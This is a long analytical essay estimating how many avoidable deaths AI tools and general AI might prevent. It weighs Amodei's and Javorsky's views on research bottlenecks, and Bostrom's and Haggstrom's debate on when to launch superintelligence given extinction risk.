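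Diagnostic errors in the United States provide a rough check from a rich country. Topol (2026) cites a Johns Hopkins estimate that these errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. About 371,000 of them die, although the researchers extrapolated from error rates for a limited set of diseases, and other estimates are much lower. With a reach of 0.5 to 0.8 and a rescue rate of 0.1 to 0.5, AI would avert 19,000 to 148,000 of these deaths. Scaled up to the EU's larger population, the range is 25,000 to 200,000, and Deloitte's estimate of 400,000 is about twice the upper end. The difference would be smaller if AI also corrected treatment errors.

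### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the middle value in the largest row, 300,000 deaths averted by applying all tools to poor-quality care, and varies one input at a time. The range for the number of deaths comes from the least and most demanding baselines that Kruk and colleagues tried.

| Input varied | Range | Deaths averted a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from poor-quality care | 3.2–7.6 million | 192,000–456,000 |
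| Fixable share | 0.3–0.6 | 212,000–424,000 |
| Reach | 0.5–0.8 | 237,000–379,000 |
| Rescue rate | 0.1–0.5 | 134,000–671,000 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the rescue rate, which changes it by a factor of five. The rescue rate is also the input that a trial could measure directly. Such a trial would be impractical in primary care, where deaths are rare, but feasible in hospitals. A trial that tested a language model in Indian or Nigerian hospitals and counted deaths would narrow the estimate more than another study of errors in notes.

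Diabetes shows how few patients a diagnosis may save when treatment is scarce. *Estimated effect of increased diagnosis, treatment, and control of diabetes* cites surveys in 28 low- and middle-income countries in which 77 percent of diabetes cases were undiagnosed, untreated or uncontrolled. In a similar group of 55 countries, fewer than 5 percent of people with diabetes received the treatment recommended to protect them from heart disease. Many could not get or afford the drugs. Software that found every undiagnosed patient would save few of them if they then had the same low chance of getting treatment.

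Multiplying averages also leaves out any correlation between the share of patients AI reaches and the share of those it saves. Suppose that half of the deaths occur in well-supplied clinics, where AI would save 50 percent of the patients it reaches, and half in poorly supplied ones, where it would save 10 percent. If AI reaches 50 percent of patients in both, it saves 15 percent of all these patients. If it reaches 80 percent in the well-supplied clinics and 20 percent in the others, it saves 21 percent, although average reach is the same. AI is likely to reach more patients in well-supplied clinics, because these also tend to have more reliable electricity and computers. The formula could therefore underestimate the total share saved, even though the poorest patients would benefit least.

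### Near-term delivery and new treatments

The ranges in the tables assume that AI has already spread widely. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a programme in January 2026 to bring AI to African primary care. The programme has $50 million and aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028, equal to about 1 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's nearly 100,000 public health facilities.

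If AI tools reached 10 percent of patients within five years, they would prevent between 15,000 and 150,000 deaths a year from poor-quality care, or 0.1 to 1 percent of all avoidable deaths. Over those five years, reach matters more than the rescue rate, because reach could plausibly be 1 percent or 20 percent. Better models would not increase reach much, but cheaper models that run offline on a phone might.

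New treatments should be counted separately, because most of the deaths they would avert are not among the 15.6 million. If narrow AI raised the phase 1 success rate from 60 to 75 percent across the industry and later success rates stayed the same, approvals would rise by a quarter. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so a quarter more would be about 12 a year, or 120 over a decade.

The number of deaths those drugs would avert is highly uncertain, because most new drugs save few lives and a handful save very many. If each drug averted an average of 1,000 deaths a year worldwide, 120 extra drugs would avert 120,000 deaths a year. With an average of 100, the total would be 12,000, and with an average of 10,000, it would be 1.2 million. Since drugs now spend about ten years in clinical development, the full effect would take about 20 years. Over decades, new treatments found with narrow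 tools could therefore matter as much as better delivery, but the uncertainty is too large to add the two figures.

For some diseases, better delivery of existing care would help more than a new drug. *Estimating the health and macroeconomic burdens of tuberculosis in India, 2021–2040* models both, and estimates that diagnosing and treating 90 percent of cases would avoid 6.3 million deaths over 20 years. This would cut the average time a person spends infectious by 89 percent, about three times as much as a new treatment that works against all strains would, and the benefits would come sooner. *Global health 2050* quotes a description of diagnosis as "the weakest aspect of TB care and control". For dementia, by contrast, better delivery of today's drugs would prevent hardly any deaths.

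Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would also give more weight to better delivery. People who die from poor-quality care lose about 44 years of life on average (224 million years among 5.0 million people), compared with 30 for all deaths worldwide, partly because many of them are newborns.

### Sharing the credit with drugs and staff

Preventing nearly any death in these estimates takes something besides AI. In the Indian model, the 6.3 million people survive because somebody diagnoses their tuberculosis and clinics then treat them for months. An analyst could credit a screening programme with saving all 6.3 million, since nobody would have treated them without a diagnosis, but could just as fairly credit the drug supplier or the nurses with saving the same people.

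Estimates of the share of a disease's burden that each improvement could remove can add up to more than 100 percent. In the Brazilian tuberculosis model, eliminating delays before diagnosis would remove 71 percent of the burden of illness and early death, eliminating lasting damage in survivors would remove 41 percent, and keeping every patient in treatment would remove 10 percent. These figures sum to 122 percent because some of the same harm is counted more than once.

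The number of lives credited to AI can depend heavily on the method used to estimate it. Suppose that, of 100 patients who would otherwise die, better diagnosis by AI alone would save 5, a reliable drug supply alone would save 20, and the two together would save 50. AI then saves 30 people in a clinic that already has the drugs, but only 5 in a clinic that doesn't. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. It credits AI with 17.5 of the 50 lives and the drugs with 32.5.

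For a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, the right measure is what the system would add to existing care. In the Taiwan trial, the doctors and intensive care beds were already in place and the alert was the only planned difference between the two groups, so the whole estimated effect is attributable to the alert. The Shapley value is better suited to deciding how much of a large joint programme's benefit to attribute to AI. Estimating AI's share of the world's avoidable deaths requires that kind of attribution, because averting hundreds of thousands of deaths in poor countries would also take drugs, tests and staff that many clinics lack.

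If every death averted required AI, drugs and staff, each would get a third of the credit. The middle estimate for all tools would fall from 410,000 deaths a year to about 140,000, or 0.9 percent of avoidable deaths. The estimate for narrow systems would fall from 190,000 to about 60,000, or 0.4 percent. The same number of people would be saved, but a government that budgeted only for the software would save far fewer.

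## Arguments that the largest benefits need general AI, and the replies

Even on generous assumptions, AI tools that improve or extend today's care would avert only about a tenth of avoidable deaths. People who expect far more from AI are counting on it to find new treatments, make poor countries richer or slow ageing, and they usually assume that only general AI could do so. Some of their arguments support a need for AI that is broad or can act on its own, but others show only that medicine needs more capable AI, whether general or narrow.

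### AI that does all of a biologist's work

Amodei bases his forecast on what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, including directing laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, for days or weeks without supervision. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, but only once such a system exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the level of AI he expects to bring these benefits is also the level that worries him.

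Amodei uses an idea from economics to explain how much such a system could achieve. Just as extra pilots do not help an air force that has run out of planes, extra intelligence does not help a researcher who is waiting for cells to grow. He names five things that can limit the returns to intelligence: the slow pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells.

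Amodei still thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. He guesses powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

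The tenfold figure describes how many discoveries arrive each year, and each one may still take a long time. If a laboratory needs five years to develop a new method, 10 laboratories produce two methods a year on average and 100 produce 20, but the first still takes five years. A project that spends 30 percent of its time waiting for cells, animals and patients would become only 3.3 times as fast (1 / 0.3) even if thinking were instantaneous. Amodei accepts this limit, which is why he doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

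### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, rejects the premise that research is short of intelligence. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that the time it takes medical knowledge to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to, by some estimates, 73 days by 2020, yet cancer mortality and drug approvals barely moved. Five-year survival for oesophageal cancer rose only from 20 percent to 21.9 percent in 14 years. She also told the Center for Humane Technology that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support.

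Some of this evidence is weak. Knowledge that doubled every 73 days would grow 32-fold in a year, but no sensible measure of medical understanding has grown that fast. The FDA approved about 25 new drugs a year in the 2000s and now approves about 50. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, although much of that is because fewer people smoke. Amodei's argument is about exceptional scientists, and a surplus of ordinary ones doesn't show that exceptional ones would add little.

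Javorsky is more persuasive about what else holds research back. The table lists her main examples, drawn from the essay's summary and the interview, and adds what a general system might change.

| Limit | Javorsky's evidence | What general AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| No simple laws | With processors covering the Earth, simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe | AI may not need to simulate every atom, as AlphaFold did not |
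| Poor data | Hospitals designed health records for billing, and up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate | It could sort out messy records and flag doubtful results, but not recover measurements that nobody took |
| Misleading animal tests | 97 percent of cures in mice fail in people | It could help design better tests on human tissue |
| Slow diseases | Most trials in cancer and Alzheimer's follow patients for five or six years | It could look for earlier signs that a treatment works |
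| Weak incentives | New antibiotics sell too little to repay their cost | It could make trials cheaper, but not make anyone buy the drug |
| Old regulations | A drug that works very well in 30 percent of patients may fail a trial that averages over all of them | It could help predict who will benefit, but regulators would have to accept the prediction |

General AI could ease several of these limits, but so could narrow AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists steps in drug testing that AI might soon replace, such as predicting toxicity, choosing doses and finding early signs that a drug is working. Researchers can train a specialised model for each of these defined tasks, and Javorsky recommends several of the same uses. Both also agree that regulators should be able to approve promising drugs sooner. Amodei warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" an approval process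 that already takes seven to eight years.

Data from people may be the hardest limit for any AI to overcome. Javorsky's model for collecting it is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 volunteers for about 20 years with detailed scans and blood tests. Researchers have used ordinary machine learning on this data to predict Alzheimer's disease years before diagnosis. An AI agent with a robotic laboratory could produce huge amounts of data from cells, but it could not collect 20 years of health data from people any faster than UK Biobank did.

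### Trials with fewer patients

Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months.

Javorsky replies that Covid was an unusually easy case. People fell ill within days of exposure, so a trial could finish quickly, and scientists had already worked on mRNA for over a decade. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that drug company executives also doubt that AI can bypass trials.

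The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Trials enroll roughly 6,000 participants per approved drug, including those who take drugs that fail, so the FDA's 50 approvals a year require about 300,000 people. Ten times as many approvals would require three million. Keeping the number at 300,000 would require an average effect about 3.2 times as large (√10), or far fewer failed drugs.

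Trials can also detect a larger effect sooner, but only after enough patients in the comparison group have got worse. In advanced cancer, that can happen within months. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds could take decades to test, however well it works, unless regulators accept a surrogate outcome. Amodei's timetable is therefore more plausible for treating advanced disease than for preventing it.

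Some of the obstacles Javorsky describes have little to do with science. Her example is halicin, an antibiotic that a neural network identified in 2020. She says it is unavailable because antibiotics are unprofitable, not because the science failed. Nobody has shown that halicin works in people, so the science may still fail, but she is right that more intelligence would not make new antibiotics profitable.

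Javorsky also objects to the cost of superintelligence. Investors were expected to spend $540 billion on it in 2026, while the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, or 1.3 percent of that amount. This comparison leaves out drug companies, which spend well over $200 billion a year on research. Investors who gave up on superintelligence also might not fund cancer research instead.

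The obstacle in this debate is missing knowledge. Amodei's argument supports generality, agency and greater ability together, because his virtual biologist needs all three. The argument is somewhat weaker when they are considered separately, because narrow systems can predict toxicity and a general tool can suggest experiments for people to run. The case for agents is strongest where laboratories can repeat experiments quickly and cheaply, as in the GPT-5 project that made proteins outside cells.

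It will be hard to prove Amodei wrong soon. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that his 2024 essay made the timeline conditional on powerful AI, and in his 2026 policy essay he still expected to wait a year or two for it. The success rate in phase 2 trials would give an earlier indication. If general agents help choose and test drug targets for several years and still only about a third of drugs get through phase 2, a lack of intelligence was probably not the main obstacle. If the success rate rises sharply without better patient data, that would count against Javorsky's view.

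### Choosing which problem to solve

A narrow system can only work on a problem that somebody has already defined. Before training it, developers have to decide what it should predict, find enough examples and choose a measure of success. They won't build a narrow system to answer a question nobody has thought of, even if it is the most valuable one. A general system trained on the whole scientific literature might identify that question before people do.

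Amodei's main example is CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. He believes that scientists who were better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of similar discoveries.

The 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its use as an editing tool are weaker evidence for this argument than they seem. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in the DNA of *E. coli* but did not know what they did. In 2005, several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they found using genetic databases far larger than any that existed in 1987. Experiments confirmed the immune function in 2007, and the editing tool followed in 2012. Even a brilliant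 scientist could not have deduced the tool from the literature available in 1990. A better thinker might have saved several years after 2005, but much of the earlier delay was due to a lack of data.

General models may provide more direct evidence. According to Mion, Anthropic's model Claude discovered a molecular machine in September 2026 that may edit genes in a new way. If the machine proves useful, the discovery would closely match the kind Amodei predicts.

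Critics can reply that human experts already choose good problems. Biologists knew for decades that predicting a protein's shape from its sequence would be valuable. They opened a public database of structures in 1971 and began a regular prediction contest in 1994. When DeepMind took up the problem, it already had a clear goal, training data and a fair test. Javorsky's roadmap lists ten areas where AI tools already help or soon could, from blood tests for early cancer to finding new uses for old drugs. In her view, most of these need funding and data more than new ideas. A system that proposes more tools adds little while promising ones go unfunded.

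Experts do not always choose well, though, as the high failure rate in phase 2 suggests. Javorsky herself criticises what she calls the "amyloid mafia" pattern, after the long dominance of one theory about the protein amyloid in Alzheimer's research. One of her remedies is AI that draws attention to contrarian hypotheses. Such a system would have to read across many fields, so even her plan seems to have a place for general AI.

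The need to choose problems is therefore an argument for general systems, but not for ones that act on their own, because a person can read a list of hypotheses and decide which to test. Choosing problems may also require a more capable system, because it would have to tell promising ideas from merely unusual ones.

A fair test would compare drug targets that general AI chose with targets that experts chose using narrow tools. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 36 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 200 drugs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. If a comparison of that size found no difference, that would be strong evidence against the argument. The small Stanford study of liver scarring is the closest to such a test so far.

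### Poverty, staff and broad automation

Many avoidable deaths persist because poor countries lack trained staff, money, supplies or effective institutions. If a woman bleeds to death because her clinic has no blood, for example, a better drug target would not have saved her. General AI might reduce these deaths without any new discoveries, by doing ordinary work more cheaply and making whole economies richer.

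The best-developed case that this kind of automation matters most is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They start from US data for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour worked grew about 1.9 percent a year. Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research probably about as much, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from investment in capital such as machines and buildings, and some of the rest from better management and learning on the job.

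The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in research. They conclude that even if AI could fully automate research, using it for everything else would be worth more.

They also expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before it automates medical research. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that AI could perform only six by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, operating equipment or running long projects with other people. By the time AI could do the whole job, it could probably do most other jobs too. If they are right, the virtual biologist would arrive after large upheavals in the rest of the economy.

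Epoch AI's argument is about economic value, and Epoch does not estimate deaths. A cheap vaccine adds little to measured output but can save millions of lives, so research could account for a small share of economic growth but a large share of health gains. Both views have some historical support. According to *History of Medicine* (2025), the great gains in lifespan over the past two centuries depended on sanitation, nutrition and workplace reforms as well as on vaccines and antibiotics.

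Fast growth could pay for a lot of health care. Amodei puts average income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a person. If a country at that level spends 5 percent of its income on health, it spends $100 a year per person. After ten years of 2 percent annual growth in income per person, the same share would be $122. With 20 percent growth, which Amodei describes as a dream scenario for the developing world, it would be $619.

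Poor countries could benefit without becoming as rich as the United States. According to Kruk and colleagues' figures, care as good as in China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile would prevent about two-thirds of treatable deaths. This strengthens the case for growth because much smaller gains in income might be enough. But those countries achieved good care without general AI.

### Why distribution could fail again

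The main objection to relying on growth is that rich countries can already easily afford to get far more existing medicines to the poorest patients, but have chosen not to. Measles still kills more than 100,000 people a year, about 60 years after the first vaccine. Donors cut health aid in 2025, while companies were spending record sums on AI. At $5,000 a life, 1 percent of the $540 billion that Javorsky cites would save about a million people, if enough programmes could save lives at that cost.

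Amodei largely accepts this problem. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent treatments, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to overcome with intelligence. In his policy essay he also warns that AI could bring very fast growth and extreme inequality together. Automation could even hurt poor countries if rich ones no longer need the cheap factory labour that helped East Asia develop.

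The strength of the objection depends on where the growth happens. If AI makes Kenya richer, its government can hire more nurses without asking foreign donors, but if AI mainly makes the United States richer, Kenyan patients still depend on those donors' generosity. Wealth at home is not always enough for better health either. People in Costa Rica live slightly longer on average than people in the United States, with about a fifth of the income.

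Amodei also replies that new medicines usually reach people once they exist. That is less true in poor countries, as the treatment gap in diabetes shows. But some inventions need less delivery than others. A single-dose vaccine is easier to provide than a daily pill. Amodei suggests using gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry disease. A gene drive against malaria could protect people who never visit a clinic, although governments would first have to agree to release it.

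Broad automation provides the clearest case for agents, because software that only advises a worker does not replace much of the work. It also supports the case for general systems, but less strongly, because tractors, looms and computers greatly raised incomes one task at a time, and a large collection of narrow systems could continue this more slowly. The argument from automation would look weak if countries that automated quickly grew richer but deaths from treatable conditions fell no faster there than in similar countries. That would suggest that access to care depends more on politics and institutions than on income.

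### Ageing and diseases without good treatments

About 44 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year are outside Kruk and colleagues' total of avoidable deaths. Some of these are avoidable too, because the total leaves out rich countries and many conditions. But many are deaths of old people whose illnesses no health system can cure. If general AI could treat the causes of ageing, it could postpone far more deaths than better care could.

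Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease. Doctors now cure most patients with testicular cancer or childhood leukaemia, but the claim is true of Alzheimer's disease and most heart failure. Current tools have the least to offer for these diseases, because nobody knows which targets would work and models have few successful treatments to learn from.

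Ageing is an attractive target because it raises the risk of nearly all these diseases. Curing any one of them would add only a few years to the average adult life, but slowing ageing would do much more.

Suppose the most common age at death is 87 and treatment halves the speed of ageing from age 30, so that the risk of dying doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. If risk rises at a steady percentage rate, deaths peak when the yearly risk of dying equals that rate. Halving the rate therefore halves the risk at which deaths peak. People now reach that lower risk at 79, after 49 years of ageing from age 30. With treatment, the same ageing would take 98 years, so the most common age at death would be 128. To raise it from 87 to 150 by preventing diseases alone, medicine would have to cut the risk of dying at every age by a factor of about 235 (2^(63/8)).

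Amodei predicts lifespans of 150. He argues that this is "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. Lifeboat reports that he was more conditional at Davos in 2025, where he said that doubling the human lifespan in five to ten years is "not at all crazy" if it would otherwise take 100 years and AI can fit a century of biology into that time.

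Past gains in life expectancy do not support the first premise, because they came largely from saving children. If a quarter of people die at birth and the rest live to 60, life expectancy is 45. Saving every baby raises it to 60, even though no adult lives any longer. Rich countries have already made most of this gain and cannot repeat it.

The historical trend also gives a much lower figure than 150. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That's Good* (2026) calculates that global life expectancy rose by about a quarter of a year annually during the 20th century. At that pace it would reach 91 by 2100 and pass 150 only in the mid-24th century, which the author considers almost certainly a fantasy. AI that compressed a century of this progress into a decade would add about 25 years to life expectancy, so doubling it would require gains well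 beyond the historical trend.

Amodei cites biological evidence that some drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. Rats live only two or three years, so laboratories can quickly see a drug's whole effect. These results make ageing look treatable, but most treatments that cure rodents fail in people.

A human trial would not necessarily take decades, because old people have a high risk of dying. Suppose a drug cut the risk for 80-year-olds by 29 percent, to that of 76-year-olds. About 16 percent of untreated 80-year-olds would die within three years, compared with 11 or 12 percent of those on the drug. A trial with about 1,000 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Drugs that work only if people start them in middle age would take much longer to test, and researchers would need a reliable surrogate outcome.

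Ageing affects every organ, so a system that can combine evidence from many fields may have an advantage over one trained on a single kind of data. But the lack of a treatment shows only that present methods are inadequate, not whether the solution will come from general AI, better narrow AI or better measurements. If researchers using narrow tools found a drug that cut deaths in a trial of 80-year-olds, the claim that treating ageing requires general AI would be wrong, although general AI might still find better drugs sooner.

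## The cost of delaying general AI and the case for tool-AI strategies

Delaying general AI costs lives if it would have saved people whom tools could not. Suppose that advanced AI could avert *B* deaths a year, and that tools would avert a share *s* of these without it. A year's delay of general AI then costs (1 − *s*)*B* lives. People who favour delay mostly want time to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity. In a world of *P* people, cutting that risk by *x* saves an expected *xP* lives, so a year's delay breaks even when

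*x* = (1 − *s*)*B* / *P*.

The table applies this to a population of 8.3 billion.

| Deaths AI could avert a year | Share tools would avert | Cost of a year's delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0 | 60 million | 0.72 |
| 60 million | 50% | 30 million | 0.36 |
| 15.6 million | 0 | 15.6 million | 0.19 |
| 15.6 million | 11% | 13.9 million | 0.17 |
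| 2 million | 20% | 1.6 million | 0.02 |

The 60 million figure is the number of deaths worldwide each year, and the 15.6 million figure is the number of avoidable deaths in low- and middle-income countries. The 11 percent is the top of the range estimated earlier for non-agentic tools. The last row is a hypothetical case with a more modest general AI.

Tools hardly change the result at the shares estimated earlier. Even a share of 11 percent lowers the break-even cut only from 0.19 to 0.17 points. This weakens a common argument for tools, that delaying general AI would do little harm because tools would provide most of the benefit anyway. Delay could still do little harm if general AI would avert far fewer deaths than its developers expect.

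Slow adoption of general AI would postpone the deaths caused by a delay without reducing their number. If general AI took 20 years to reach its full effect, a one-year delay would make each stage of that growth come a year later. The lives lost would still add up to *B*, spread over about two decades.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent and AI could avert all deaths, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it removes about a seventh of that risk. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.2 percentage points, which is more than the total risk. If AI could avert only the 15.6 million avoidable deaths, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 1.9 points.

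### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every death equally, although extinction would kill the young as well as the old. The average person who died in 2023 lost about 30 years of life, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths lowers the largest figure in the table from 0.72 to 0.54 points.

It also ignores people who are not yet born, and including them can change the answer. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers the view that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. On this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the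 risk by one in a billion, about one seven-millionth of the table's highest figure.

Nobody knows the value of *B*, and it is probably linked to the risk. An AI able to end most disease would be more dangerous than one that could only improve drug trials, and Amodei expects the benefits and the worst dangers to appear at the same level of ability. It would therefore be a mistake to assume the benefits of superintelligence but only the risks of today's chatbots.

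### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the most detailed argument against long delays. It takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, the present is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without new medicine.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year, so people live about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

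(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the risk of failure. That is true for any risk below 97 percent.

This striking result depends on the long lifespan. The next table varies the assumptions in the same model.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching adds years |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years after a successful launch | 97% |
| 1,400 years, but each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% |
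| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, when tools alone would give people 50 | 17% |
| 43.3 years | 8% |

The 60-year case is Bostrom's example of a world in which AI improves medicine but does not stop ageing. The last row adds only the 3.3 years that adults would gain from curing a disease responsible for a quarter of their deaths. This gain from tools halves the acceptable risk in the 60-year case, but lowers it by less than one percentage point if superintelligence gives people 1,400 years.

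Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch, *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, *p*₀ the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which that risk falls. The wait that maximises expected life-years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, it gives these waits:

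| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18.0 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay before launch is short when safety improves very quickly, because the safety work is soon done, and it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Some of the recommended launches are still extremely dangerous. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent.

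The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but among 8.3 billion people it implies about 208 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real death rates are lower at first and rise as people age. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year, the formula gives no wait at the model's death rate, but about 11 years at today's actual rate of 0.72 percent. That estimate is too high, because today's population would age during the wait, but even a death rate of 1 percent gives more than five years.

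### What the richer models change

One of Bostrom's later models gives extra years less value the longer a person has already lived, so a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This adjustment lowers the acceptable risk in the simplest model from 97 to 93 percent. Giving less weight to the future usually favours waiting, but it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

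A more important change lets the pace of safety research vary. Researchers can study only weaker versions of the system until it exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In most of these scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years between building the system and releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, the best plan also includes speeding up the earlier stage so that the period of rapid safety progress starts sooner.

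Another version adds safety tests, which developers run each time they have cut the system's risk by a further fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the remaining risk, so a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent chance passes eight times in ten. A single pass therefore does little to distinguish the two, but repeated tests are better at exposing terrible systems. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they do not, rather than set a launch date in advance.

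The models also allow for medicine to improve before superintelligence arrives, and this is where tools could matter most. In Bostrom's example, treatments cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would face in ten years at today's death rates (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5). He accepts that specialised AI could produce such treatments, and considers this more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, partly because new medicines need long trials.

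### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish their importance. Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not consider the person-affecting stance the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and worth studying separately. He adds that governments already give little weight to people who have not been conceived.

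Even a little concern for future generations makes a large difference. In the case above, a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would be 16 percent instead of 32.

Haggstrom also argues that the models leave out what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject the question outright. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom compares AI development with surgery, but a surgeon asks the patient before a risky operation, and AI development has no obvious equivalent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, though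 this does not answer the objection about consent. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. If only a tenth of people would get the life-extending treatments and everyone else would live as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). The acceptable risk would still be 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

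Critics go further, arguing that in the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom replies that 97 percent is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he does not call it acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing selected people and letting a technology develop.

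His own discussion of fairness supports launching sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may die before a safer launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. This argument is more convincing for a 90-year-old with heart failure than for a child in a poor country. The child is most likely to die of something that existing medicine can prevent or treat, and would lose a whole lifetime if the launch failed.

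The case for speed would also be weaker if extra years stopped being valuable after a full life of about 70. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may be tired of life at 80 because of illness, which superintelligence would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

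Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom still worries that policymakers will act on it. He calls the paper's stated restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. The reader he had most in mind was Amodei, who he feared would use the paper to justify going faster.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

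In November 2026 Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic put off pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

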